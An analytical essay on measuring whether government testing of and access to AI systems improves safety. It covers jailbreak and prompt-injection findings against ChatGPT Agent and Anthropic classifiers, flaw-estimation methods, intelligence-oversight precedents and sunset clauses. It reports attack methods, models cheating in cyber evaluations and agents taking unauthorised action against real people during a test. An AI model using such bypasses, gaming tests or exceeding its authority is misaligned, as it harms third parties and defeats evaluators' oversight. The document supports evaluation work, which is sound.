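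## How could one tell whether testing before release made a model safer?

Testing a model before release makes it safer only if the tests lead the developer to fix something it would otherwise have fixed later or not at all. The easiest figures to find about government testing, such as CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, count how many tests were run, not whether they led to fixes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise listed testing more systems than ever among its achievements of 2025. The Next Web wrote that CAISI's evaluations "presumably" found capabilities that informed policy decisions, but it gave no example.

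### One flaw, from discovery to harm

Suppose government testers find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden requests. They report it, the developer fixes it, and fewer people suffer attacks planned with the model's help. An evaluator could measure something at each step.

| Step | What to measure | Examples of what testers or developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find the flaw | Date, severity, hours of work, whether the developer already knew | Universal jailbreaks in every system AISI tested, and two flaws that CAISI found in an OpenAI product |
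| Testers report it | Date, and whether the developer could reproduce it | More than a dozen AISI reports to OpenAI in 2025 |
| The developer repairs it | Date, and whether the attack or a variation still works | A repair within one business day, and a repair that AISI could not verify |
| Fewer people are harmed | Attacks that used the flaw, or the effort attackers need to find another | The expert time AISI needed to break two models' safeguards |

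The dates of the repair and the launch matter because, without government testing, the developer would usually have fixed the same flaw later. Suppose the developer fixes a jailbreak on 10 June, after the government reports it, and launches the model on 1 July. If its own staff would otherwise have fixed it on 10 August, government testing prevented 40 days of public exposure. If they would have fixed it on 20 June, government testing prevented none, although the testers' report would be the same in both cases.

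### Repairs that followed government reports

The clearest case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws that could let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which plants instructions for the agent in material it reads, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

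This is strong evidence that CAISI's report prompted the repair. OpenAI calls the flaws novel, so it presumably didn't know about them, but nobody knows how long they would have lasted without the report. CAISI found them in the released product, after early access had helped it learn how the system worked. The case is therefore better evidence for giving government testers access than for testing before release.

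AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Its reports led OpenAI to change product settings, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

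But unlike real attackers, AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system and didn't face account bans, which OpenAI had switched off for it. These advantages help testers find more flaws, but real attackers might never have found some of those flaws. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard tests, which might have caught some of the same flaws.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government tests of the classifiers the company uses to block jailbreaks. Testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also disguised harmful exchanges in a code that the classifiers missed, and Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards. A redesign takes much more work than a patch, which suggests that this second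 finding mattered. But Anthropic was also getting reports from the public through bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, and it does not say how many of the government's findings were new.

CyberScoop called the flaws that the two companies described "previously undiscovered". Even if a flaw was new when testers reported it, the developer might have found it a week later without them. Neither company estimates how many attacks its fixes prevented, and both have reasons to speak well of governments that regulate them and buy from them.

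Government testers are most likely to make a difference where they know things that companies can't easily learn. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons. Few private testers could have replaced the agency's expertise. Anthropic says early data suggest the classifier works well on real conversations.

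Later cases show that repairs are hard to confirm. AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

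AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company worked to reproduce and block the ones AISI reported, but that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also measured the effect of its repairs on a jailbreak found by its own automated search. An attacker using it could get past the safeguards and complete 10% of the tasks in a cyber test before the repairs, and none after them. This shows that OpenAI blocked that jailbreak, but not how hard it would be to find another.

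A better measure is the time skilled testers need to find a new jailbreak. AISI reported that finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier. But government testing is only one possible reason for the difference, since developers also had six more months to improve their own safeguards.

Even a lasting repair prevents little harm if attackers can do as well with another model. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven. An attacker who had to switch to Kimi K3 would therefore have been less capable but still able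 to do harm.

### Counting what the government added

If the developer and the government keep separate lists of flaws, an evaluator can compare them to count the flaws that only the government found. Suppose the developer finds 40 flaws, the government finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The government found 5 flaws that the developer missed, raising the total from 40 to 45.

The overlap can also be used to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Here, the developer found 15 of the government's 20 flaws, or 75%. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 40 are 75% of the total:

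**estimated total = developer's flaws × government's flaws / shared flaws = 40 × 20 / 15 ≈ 53**

That leaves about eight flaws that nobody has found. Chance alone gives the estimated total a margin of error of about ten, although the true total can't be lower than the 45 flaws already found.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that all flaws are about equally easy to find, and that the set of flaws doesn't change between the two searches. Someone must also decide correctly whether two reports describe the same flaw.

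Shared methods violate the first assumption. If both teams run the same automated attacks, they will find and miss the same flaws, so the overlap will be large and the estimated total too low. Sharing information can have the opposite effect. Anthropic gave government testers its list of known vulnerabilities. If the testers then looked for different ones, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would be too high.

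A bigger problem arises when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose the model in the example has another 60 flaws that neither team's methods can detect. Neither list includes them, so the estimate stays at 53 while the true total is about 113.

Repairs between the two searches also distort the estimate. If the developer repairs ten of the 15 shared flaws before the government starts, the government finds only ten flaws, five of them shared, and the formula gives a total of 80. AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds of testing and repair, so this method would be unreliable for their results unless somebody ran both searches on the same frozen version.

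Evaluators should also count serious flaws separately, using definitions of severity agreed before the tests. The five extra flaws the government found might all be trivial, or one of them might let an attacker do something that none of the other 44 allows.

Published totals rarely allow even a rough estimate of how much safer testing made a model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 scientists recruited to test ChatGPT Agent made 110 attempts to misuse it, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. It also reports seven universal exploits and emphasises AISI's part in the testing. The 16 attempts and seven exploits do not necessarily amount to 23 separate flaws, because several may rely on the same weakness.

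### Stronger designs

A developer could plant known flaws in the copy it gives to testers. If government testers find seven of ten planted flaws, they have probably missed some real ones too. Giving the same copy to a private team would show whether the government finds flaws that others don't. The hidden-goal experiment described earlier used a similar method. The main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The developer also has to keep the planted flaws out of the released model.

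A less demanding method is to seal the findings. The developer's and the government's testers each write down what they found, with dates, and deposit their lists with an outsider before they talk to each other. This stops the developer from claiming afterwards that it already knew about an embarrassing flaw, and stops the government from taking credit for flaws the developer found first. The drawbacks are some duplicated work and a short delay before the developer sees the government's list. The delay puts few people at risk before release, but after release testers should report serious flaws at once.

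Evaluators could also choose at random which team tests first. In half of releases, the government would test first and a private team would then test the repaired model. In the other half, they would swap. If the government keeps finding serious flaws after the private team has finished, its testing adds something to private testing. But each company releases few major models a year, so results would accumulate slowly.

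The most direct way to find out whether government testing makes a model safer is to assign that testing at random across risk areas. For example, a developer and CAISI could list 24 narrow areas of roughly equal concern, such as password theft or attacks on industrial controls. CAISI would test 12 of them, chosen at random, and the developer would test all 24 as usual. A separate team that doesn't know which areas CAISI tested would then measure how long it takes to break the safeguards in each area. If the safeguards take longer to break on average in the 12 areas CAISI tested, its work probably helped.

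With 24 areas, the trial would reliably detect only a very large effect, of more than one standard deviation. Repairs prompted by testing one area can also make untested areas safer, as probably happened when Anthropic redesigned its safeguards, and this would make testing look less useful in a trial than it was. CAISI should test the most dangerous area regardless and exclude it from the random draw, because no responsible agency would leave that area to chance.

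### Does 30 days of early access prevent attacks?

The 30-day window in the White House order is based on a different claim, that a head start lets defenders patch flaws in other software before attackers get the same model. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding these flaws and distributing patches.

To test the claim, an evaluator would need six dates for each flaw: when someone discovered it, when they told the software's maker, when the maker released a patch, when organisations installed it, when attackers first used the flaw, and when the model became public. A patch protects an organisation only after it has been installed, but many studies could stop at the patch's release because that date is easy to find.

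Comparing whole products is a better way to judge early access than measuring the share of known flaws that organisations patched before an attack. A powerful model may find thousands of flaws that attackers would never have noticed, and patching them raises that share without preventing any attacks.

Suppose the clearinghouse can check only 100 of 200 equally important products during the 30 days, and chooses them at random. Over the next six months, attackers break into systems through 12 of the checked products and 20 of the 100 unchecked ones. Early access appears to have cut the share of products attacked by eight percentage points, but the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even a study of 200 products might not show whether early access helped.

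Without random assignment, the severity of a flaw becomes a confounder. Officials and attackers both prioritise the worst flaws, so flaws patched early may be attacked more even if each patch helps. Patches can also cause attacks, because a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then target organisations that haven't updated. The date of the first attack is uncertain too, because evaluators usually know only when someone noticed it, and a well-defended bank may notice sooner than a rural hospital.

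Defenders outside government also get early access. Anthropic first released Mythos to a group of launch partners, and The Next Web reported that the model had found thousands of serious bugs, some of them decades old. The number of bugs found doesn't show whether any attacks were prevented. To credit the government's 30 days of early access with preventing an attack, an evaluator would have to show that the developer and its partners would not have got the same flaw patched as quickly on their own.

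OpenAI argues that defenders currently have an opportunity, because its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. It expects this opportunity to narrow as models improve. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it wants to sell the model widely, but if it is right, an early start helps defenders more now than it will later.

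Evidence from real attacks gives some reason to doubt that early access to models prevents them. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-assisted campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Finding new flaws a month earlier would not fix those weaknesses. They also warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, giving officials a model earlier could mostly add to the number of unrepaired flaws, and spending money on repairs might prevent more attacks.

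### How long should testers have?

Outside testers at AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Other evaluations lasted more than 20 working days. Longer access lets testers design their own methods and repeat or correct tests. That can matter, as when CAISI at first concluded that the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were harmless.

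Testers may be short of computing power as well as time. AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power in tests changes how capable they appear, so testers with little of it may think a model is safer than it is. AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so testers need time to read what a model did before they trust its score.

Governments can also delay testers' access to models. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did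 not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations. In October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

One could give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 now and count the serious flaws it finds that American testers and Anthropic missed. This would be better than comparing the safety of Mythos 5.1 and Astra, which would reveal little about the effect of AISI's testing because different companies built the two models and gave them to different users.

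Each additional week of testing usually finds fewer flaws. Suppose testers find ten serious flaws in the first week, five in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. A one-week test would leave eight of these flaws in the released model, while a fourth week would delay the release for everyone to find one more. That week is probably worth it if the flaw could help someone build a biological weapon, but may not be if the developer could repair the flaw within a day of finding it after launch.

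The answer also depends on whether the developer can still change the model after release. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for everyone because it runs on OpenAI's own computers. When a company lets people download a model, it can't recall the copies, so a long test before release is worth more.

Delaying a release for testing burdens people other than the testers. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations take up developers' staff and can disrupt launches. Hospitals and software makers that would use the model to find flaws in their own systems also have to wait, unless they are among the trusted partners. Testing can also cause harm directly. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that in a July 2026 incident involving its models, AISI contained the activity within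 about an hour of detecting it.

For minor updates, where a few weeks' difference in testing is unlikely to be dangerous, developers could randomly assign each update to two or four weeks of testing. Evaluators could then compare the serious flaws found after release in each group, and weigh any reduction against the extra two-week delay. For major models, testers could start before release and continue afterwards, with the developer agreeing to restrict the model if the testers find a serious problem.

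## Can effects be judged when the work is secret or the harm is rare?

Intelligence agencies keep most of their work secret, but outsiders with security clearance have sometimes managed to judge its effects. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, though not the conversations, under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. Thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan federal agency with five members, to investigate. For its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the board looked for changes in the outcomes of investigations and did not just count searches, so its method would also suit secret uses of AI.

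### The Section 215 review

The programme had clear advantages over asking phone companies for one suspect's records. Analysts could search almost at once instead of waiting days. They had five years of records, while companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. They could also see a suspect's contacts, those people's contacts, and the contacts of that second group. The board accepted that the programme had these advantages, but asked whether they had improved any investigation.

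The intelligence agencies had listed 54 cases in which this programme or another one had "contributed to a success story", 12 of which involved Section 215. For each of those 12, the board tried to establish how the phone records had helped and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting the records of particular suspects. It sorted the contributions into seven kinds, and one case could count under several.

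| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

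Officials had often cited the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. But the NSA discovered him by intercepting emails. A Section 215 search later identified the phone number of one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about from other sources. The FBI did not arrest the accomplice until January 2010, months after the plot collapsed, so getting his number quickly made no apparent difference.

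The strongest case concerned Basaaly Moalin, who lived in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his number was indirectly linked to a Somali number associated with the terrorist group Al Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation and found that he and three others were sending the group money. But his number had already come up in other FBI investigations, so agents might have found him without the tip.

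The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It accepted that a tool can be valuable without supplying the decisive clue, but thought that such a broad intrusion on privacy needed a better justification. A majority recommended ending the programme. The board's *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022) records that Congress later ended it through the USA FREEDOM Act.

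Two members dissented. Elisebeth Collins Cook agreed that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. But she thought the majority gave too much weight to thwarted attacks and too little to helping investigators set priorities and check other intelligence. Rachel Brand argued that the programme's main benefit was having the records ready for the next major plot, so its value might not be clear until one came.

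Brand was right that waiting for thwarted attacks is a poor test. Suppose serious attacks happen once every five years on average. Even if a new tool does nothing, the chance of a year without an attack is 82%. Evaluators would need about 15 years without an attack to show, at the usual 95% level, that the rate had fallen. But someone could use the same argument to defend a useless tool. In a better test, evaluators would hide a simulated plot in realistic records, give the tool to some teams at random, and see which teams find the plot sooner. The result would depend on how closely the simulated plot resembled a real one.

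### Tracing what an AI system's answer changed

Years later, the board had to reconstruct what investigators would have done without the phone records. An agency that uses AI can record much of this at the time. The analyst first writes down what she would decide, how confident she is and what she would check next. The software timestamps her note and saves it, and only then shows her the AI system's answer.

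A reviewer later checks whether the answer contained anything new to the agency and whether anyone acted on it. If both are true, the reviewer asks whether another source would have supplied the same information in time.

Suppose an analyst notices a strange login at a water company on Monday afternoon. She writes that it is probably a contractor and that she will phone the company on Wednesday. The AI system then links the login to a known group of hackers, and the company locks the account that evening. A routine scan would have found the intruder on Tuesday morning. Access to the AI system prevented the attack if the intruder was going to shut off the pumps on Monday night, but made no difference to the outcome if the attack was due on Thursday. Reviewers will often have to estimate when the attack would have happened.

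An analyst who knows an AI answer is coming may put little thought into her own first judgement, which makes the AI look more useful than it is. Hindsight makes it look less useful, because reviewers who already know a fact tend to think someone would have found it anyway. This makes it hard to test the board's suggestion that the FBI might have found Moalin without the NSA. Agencies can get better evidence by having a second analyst work on the same case without AI until the same deadline. This doubles the work, so they would do it only for a sample of cases, and not in emergencies.

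All seven of the board's categories describe successes. Reviewers of AI use would also need categories for false leads and for action against innocent people.

### Why the agency should not choose the cases

Suppose an AI system helps in 200 of an agency's 10,000 cases, does damage in 100 and changes nothing in the rest. The agency could present 12 genuine cases in which the system helped. A random sample of 300 cases would give a much fairer picture, because it would contain about six in which the system helped and three in which it did damage.

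Cases chosen by an agency can still be good evidence against a tool, though they are less convincing as evidence in its favour. The agencies had every reason to show the American board their best 12 cases, so the lack of a decisive one counts heavily against the phone-records programme.

In the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), the British barrister David Anderson examined four powers to collect data in bulk and asked whether other methods could have worked as well. His team studied some 60 cases and questioned about 85 intelligence officials, according to a summary on blog.cyberwar.nl (2016). He judged that the agencies had shown why they needed three of the powers but not yet why they needed the fourth, hacking devices in bulk, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Report of Bulk Powers Review published* (2016).

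Anderson noted that the agencies selected the case studies. But he also read internal documents in which staff discussed how useful the powers were, and they had less reason to exaggerate to colleagues.

Random samples can miss rare but important cases. If the AI system prevented one major attack in 10,000 cases, a random sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it. Reviewers should therefore also look at successes that the agency nominates and failures that staff or critics nominate, and report all three sets separately.

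Agencies may object to sampling. The board asked the NSA to measure how often another programme, which targets foreigners abroad, also picked up Americans' communications. The NSA replied that an accurate estimate would require examining too many records, and that doing so would itself intrude on Americans' privacy. In a statement attached to the 2022 report, Ed Felten, a board member trained in computer science, argued that the NSA could solve both problems with careful design and by aiming for a useful estimate instead of a very precise one.

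The arithmetic supports Felten's first point. To estimate a share of around 10% to within one percentage point, reviewers need to sample about 3,500 records, whether the agency holds a million or a billion. On the second point, the board's staff mentioned academic researchers' proposal to use secure multiparty computation, a form of cryptography that lets organisations calculate a joint total without showing each other their data.

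### When reviewers find no abuse

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 sessions, chosen at random from the million in which officials used an AI system last year, and find no abuse. If a share p of all sessions were abusive, the chance of finding none in the sample would be:

**chance of finding none = (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰**

Reviewers who randomly sample 3,000 sessions have about a 5% chance of finding no abuse if it occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions, and a smaller chance if it is more common. If they find none, statisticians therefore call 1 in 1,000 the 95% upper limit on the rate of abuse. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of sessions in the sample.

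The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But a million sessions could still contain 1,000 abuses, even if an agency truthfully announced that it had found "no evidence of abuse". To lower that upper limit to 100 abuses, reviewers would have to read 30,000 sessions.

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every abuse they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 2,000 abuses, and if they recognise one in ten, it rises to 10,000. An official who looks up a former girlfriend can enter a real case number as the reason, and the session will look normal to anyone who doesn't open the case file.

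An overseer can test the reviewers by mixing invented abuses into the sample. If the reviewers catch 40 out of 50, they miss about a fifth, and the limit rises from 1,000 abuses to 1,250. Real abusers probably hide their abuses better than test writers do, so the true figure could be higher. The limit also excludes anything officials did outside the logged system.

The number of abuses matters less when one of them could do great damage. One session in which an official looks for grounds to arrest an opposition candidate may be worse than a thousand in which staff look up their neighbours. Reviewers could read every session that names a politician, judge or journalist, and sample the rest. If 2,000 sessions name such a person, reading them all is less work than reading the random sample, and none of them is missed by chance. Officials could still avoid this check by describing a person without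 naming them.

### How a secret evaluation can earn public trust

The public can't check classified evidence, but it can learn how evaluators gathered and judged it. Before access begins, the evaluators should write down the outcome they will measure, the comparison they will make and the number of cases they will study. If the plan has to stay secret, they can publish a digital fingerprint of it. People with clearance can then check whether the evaluators changed the plan after seeing the results.

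The evaluators need clearance, but the agency should not choose them. According to the UK government's *Review of bulk powers published*, Anderson picked his own team of experts. Liberty (2016), a civil-liberties group, still objected to the appointment of former agency directors and to the two-month timetable, which it considered rushed. Former insiders can often tell when an agency is exaggerating, but the public would have more reason to trust a team that also included a known critic.

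The American board let the intelligence agencies correct mistakes in its draft account of how effective the programme had been, but did not show them its conclusions. The White House, however, received a near-final draft of the conclusions 20 days before the report's date. The board also published both dissents, so readers could see where people with access to the same secrets disagreed.

A public summary can report the design and result without revealing any target. In an invented example, evaluators might publish the following figures.

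| Stage of the review | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Cases in which staff used the AI system | 9,400 |
| Cases chosen at random for review | 300 |
| The system supplied new information | 41 |
| Staff acted on that information | 18 |
| No other source would probably have supplied it in time | 5 |
| Staff took a mistaken action because of the system | 2 |

Five cases out of 300 is 1.7%, with a margin of error from about 0.5% to 4%. Readers of the summary would learn that the system rarely changed what happened and sometimes did harm, but not how serious each case was. A legislative committee should therefore get the full classified report, question the evaluators without the agency in the room, and examine a few of the 300 cases that it chooses itself.

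An agency might object that even these totals help its enemies, who could conclude that the AI system seldom catches anyone. The agency could delay the figures by a year or publish them as ranges. For reviews of new models, De Mooy sensibly suggests classifying specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

American intelligence agencies already have a method for judging the value of their programmes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked for one in 2014, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described it in a report in February 2016. In 2022 the board's staff still listed the recommendation as "being implemented". The agencies had changed the method since 2016 without updating the public description, and the staff asked them to publish more about how they apply it. Outsiders can't tell whether the method would have revealed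 the weakness of a programme like the phone-records one.

### Signs that checks on power are weakening

Some possible effects of government access are too large and too slow for a trial. No evaluator can assign half of a country's governments to use AI and compare them with the rest. If AI replaces officials who might have refused an unlawful order, a country may discover that it has lost this check only when someone gives such an order. Overseers can instead track earlier signs that the checks on power are weakening, though every sign also has an innocent explanation.

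| Sign | Worrying reading | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff record fewer objections to orders | They are afraid, or AI has replaced those who objected | Fewer orders deserve an objection |
| Fewer people are needed for an operation | One official can act with little help | Ordinary efficiency |
| Agencies waive more limits on AI use | Exceptions have become routine | A real emergency |
| Agencies classify AI records that used to be public | They want to avoid scrutiny | The systems now handle more sensitive work |
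| Officials run more searches on politicians and journalists | They are looking for damaging material | Threats against those people have increased |

The public can see some of these signs. Forethought suggests automatically tracking executive orders, agency directives, emergency declarations, AI purchases and decisions to reclassify information, and regularly requesting usage logs under freedom-of-information law. It admits that such monitoring may work worst in classified areas, which may matter most. It also wants national-security staff to be able to report abuses to Congress. One credible insider report could be stronger evidence than any of these counts, because it would describe what someone did.

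Tracking many signs at once produces false alarms. If overseers track 20 unrelated signs, and each has a 5% chance of looking alarming in a normal year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Overseers should decide in advance which changes, or combinations of changes, would start an investigation. An alarm justifies opening the files but doesn't prove that anyone has abused power. A year without alarms is weak reassurance, especially if the officials under scrutiny supply the numbers.

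Even a clear trend would not show that AI had caused it. Overseers could test whether the signs worsen more in agencies that use AI heavily than in similar agencies that don't. But a leader who wants to escape scrutiny may dismiss inspectors and buy AI systems in the same year, and the checks on that leader would then have weakened even without the AI.

An experiment could test one step in the argument, the concern that replacing people with AI agents removes some who would refuse unlawful orders. Overseers could give the same simulated unlawful order to several teams, some of which use AI agents for work that people do in the others, and record how often someone refuses or reports it. If the teams with AI carried out the order more often, that would be some direct evidence for the concern. People who know they are in an exercise may refuse more readily than they would if their jobs were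 at stake, so the results would probably overstate how often people refuse real orders.

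## How can the end of an access period be tied to evidence?

Overseers who see a warning sign can open an investigation, but officials usually keep their access during it. A sunset clause ends a power or programme on a set date unless someone renews it, so people who want to keep an AI system have to make a case for it by then. The clause alone doesn't set how strong that case must be. Lawmakers may renew a programme because it works, because its supporters have the votes, or because they fear blame for whatever happens without it.

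*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, suggested sunset clauses for public-sector AI systems that make decisions about people, with an evaluation after, say, three years. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that cities should commission, evaluate and periodically re-commission AI systems in public spaces, as they should do with their streets.

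One of Mushkani's tests shows why a city should decide in advance what would justify re-approval. Montréal residents compared images from a model tuned to local preferences with images from the original model. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The 700 judgements for the tuned model were 70% of those that expressed a preference but only a third of the total, so a city without a rule could quote whichever figure it liked.

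### Existing duties to evaluate

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed an AI product licence prohibiting any "test or review" of the product. The school got the restriction removed at the last minute. A federal agency that accepted such a term for a high-stakes system would conflict with OMB's 2025 rules, which require agencies to "measure, monitor, and evaluate" their AI systems and to ensure that contracts don't prevent this. Agencies must also test high-impact systems in realistic conditions before launch, state the expected benefits, and watch for changes afterwards.

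Ho and his co-authors argue that older laws already provide much of the authority for continuing evaluation. The Government Performance and Results Act requires agencies to set goals and report on them, the Evidence Act requires large agencies to plan evaluations, and procurement law lets agencies check what they buy. The main obstacles, they argue, are limited independence and resources. For example, OMB requires an independent reviewer for impact assessments, but that reviewer works inside the agency.

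These federal duties generally don't bind a state benefits office. They also don't specify how large a benefit would justify keeping a system, so an agency could evaluate a tool, find no benefit, and renew it anyway. A sunset clause can prevent this if it includes a rule for interpreting the results.

### Section 702 as a test

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the best-known American example of a power used in secret that has an expiry date. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024, then let it lapse on 12 June 2026.

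The annual statistics on Section 702 mostly count activity. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. FBI searches for Americans rose from 5,518 to 7,413. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities to agencies that asked for them, almost twice as many as the year before, but the increase came from a single report about foreign hackers. None of these figures measures whether an investigation ended differently because of Section 702.

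Officials' public claims about the value of Section 702 have the same weakness. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that it contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, puts its contribution to the FBI's technical reporting on Russia at 77%. These shares suggest that losing the power would matter, but they don't show how much of the information agencies could have got another way, which was the question examined in the review of the phone-records programme.

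It is hard to prove what decided each renewal. In 2012 Congress extended the law for five years without changing it. By 2018 Congress had some evidence of the law's effect, because the oversight board that found little value in the phone records had judged Section 702 valuable against terrorism. The 2018 renewal required formal rules for searches, and the 2024 renewal wrote FBI reforms into law. Evidence of misuse therefore seems to have shaped the terms of renewal, but it is much harder to trace the influence of evidence about effects.

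Political bargaining clearly dominated the 2026 renewal. President Trump wanted an 18-month renewal without changes, but about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Congress approved a ten-day extension instead. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that the House then passed a longer renewal but attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate. Congress settled for another 45 days.

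On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, serving as acting director of national intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Trump later said he would oppose renewal without his elections bill. The most substantial dispute was over whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. This question concerns privacy as well as usefulness, and some supporters of reform agreed that the surveillance was useful.

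The lapse revealed little about the law's value because collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain valid until they expire, and the Brennan Center says the latest one runs until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared that internet companies might stop complying.

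Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to identify the targets on which it might lose intelligence and to list other ways to collect that intelligence. Agencies may already have studied this in secret, but a sunset tied to evidence would require the administration to answer months before the vote.

*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that by mid-November supporters were trying to add renewal to the annual defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the question was still unsettled on 18 November. Attaching renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass could deny lawmakers a separate vote on the warrant rule. The sunset repeatedly gave Congress a chance to demand safeguards, but it did not make renewal depend on a measured effect.

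### A twelve-month rule for a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency with 60 offices wants an AI assistant for its caseworkers. Before anyone gets access, it publishes the following terms.

| Term | What the agency commits to |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Share of claims decided correctly within 30 days, currently 60% |
| Smallest gain worth the cost | 3 percentage points |
| Limit on harm | No more than 1 extra wrongful refusal per 100 claims, on the best estimate |
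| Phased start | 30 offices, chosen at random, start on 1 January, and the rest wait for the decision |
| Independent analyst | A university team, paid in advance, with direct access to the data |
| Publication date | 30 September, whatever the result |
| Decision date | 31 October |
| End of access | 31 December, unless the rule allows renewal |

The 3-point minimum comes from the tool's price. The tool would cost $600,000 a year across all offices, which handle 100,000 claims a year. The agency already spends about $200 on overtime for each extra claim it decides correctly and on time. To be worth its cost, the tool must therefore produce 3,000 more correct, on-time decisions a year, or 3 per 100 claims.

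The limit on harm is separate because an assistant could speed up many correct decisions while causing staff to refuse more eligible families. Reviewers who don't know which offices have the tool re-decide 100 randomly chosen claims from each office, all received between January and June. They finish by the end of August, leaving the analyst a month to write the report.

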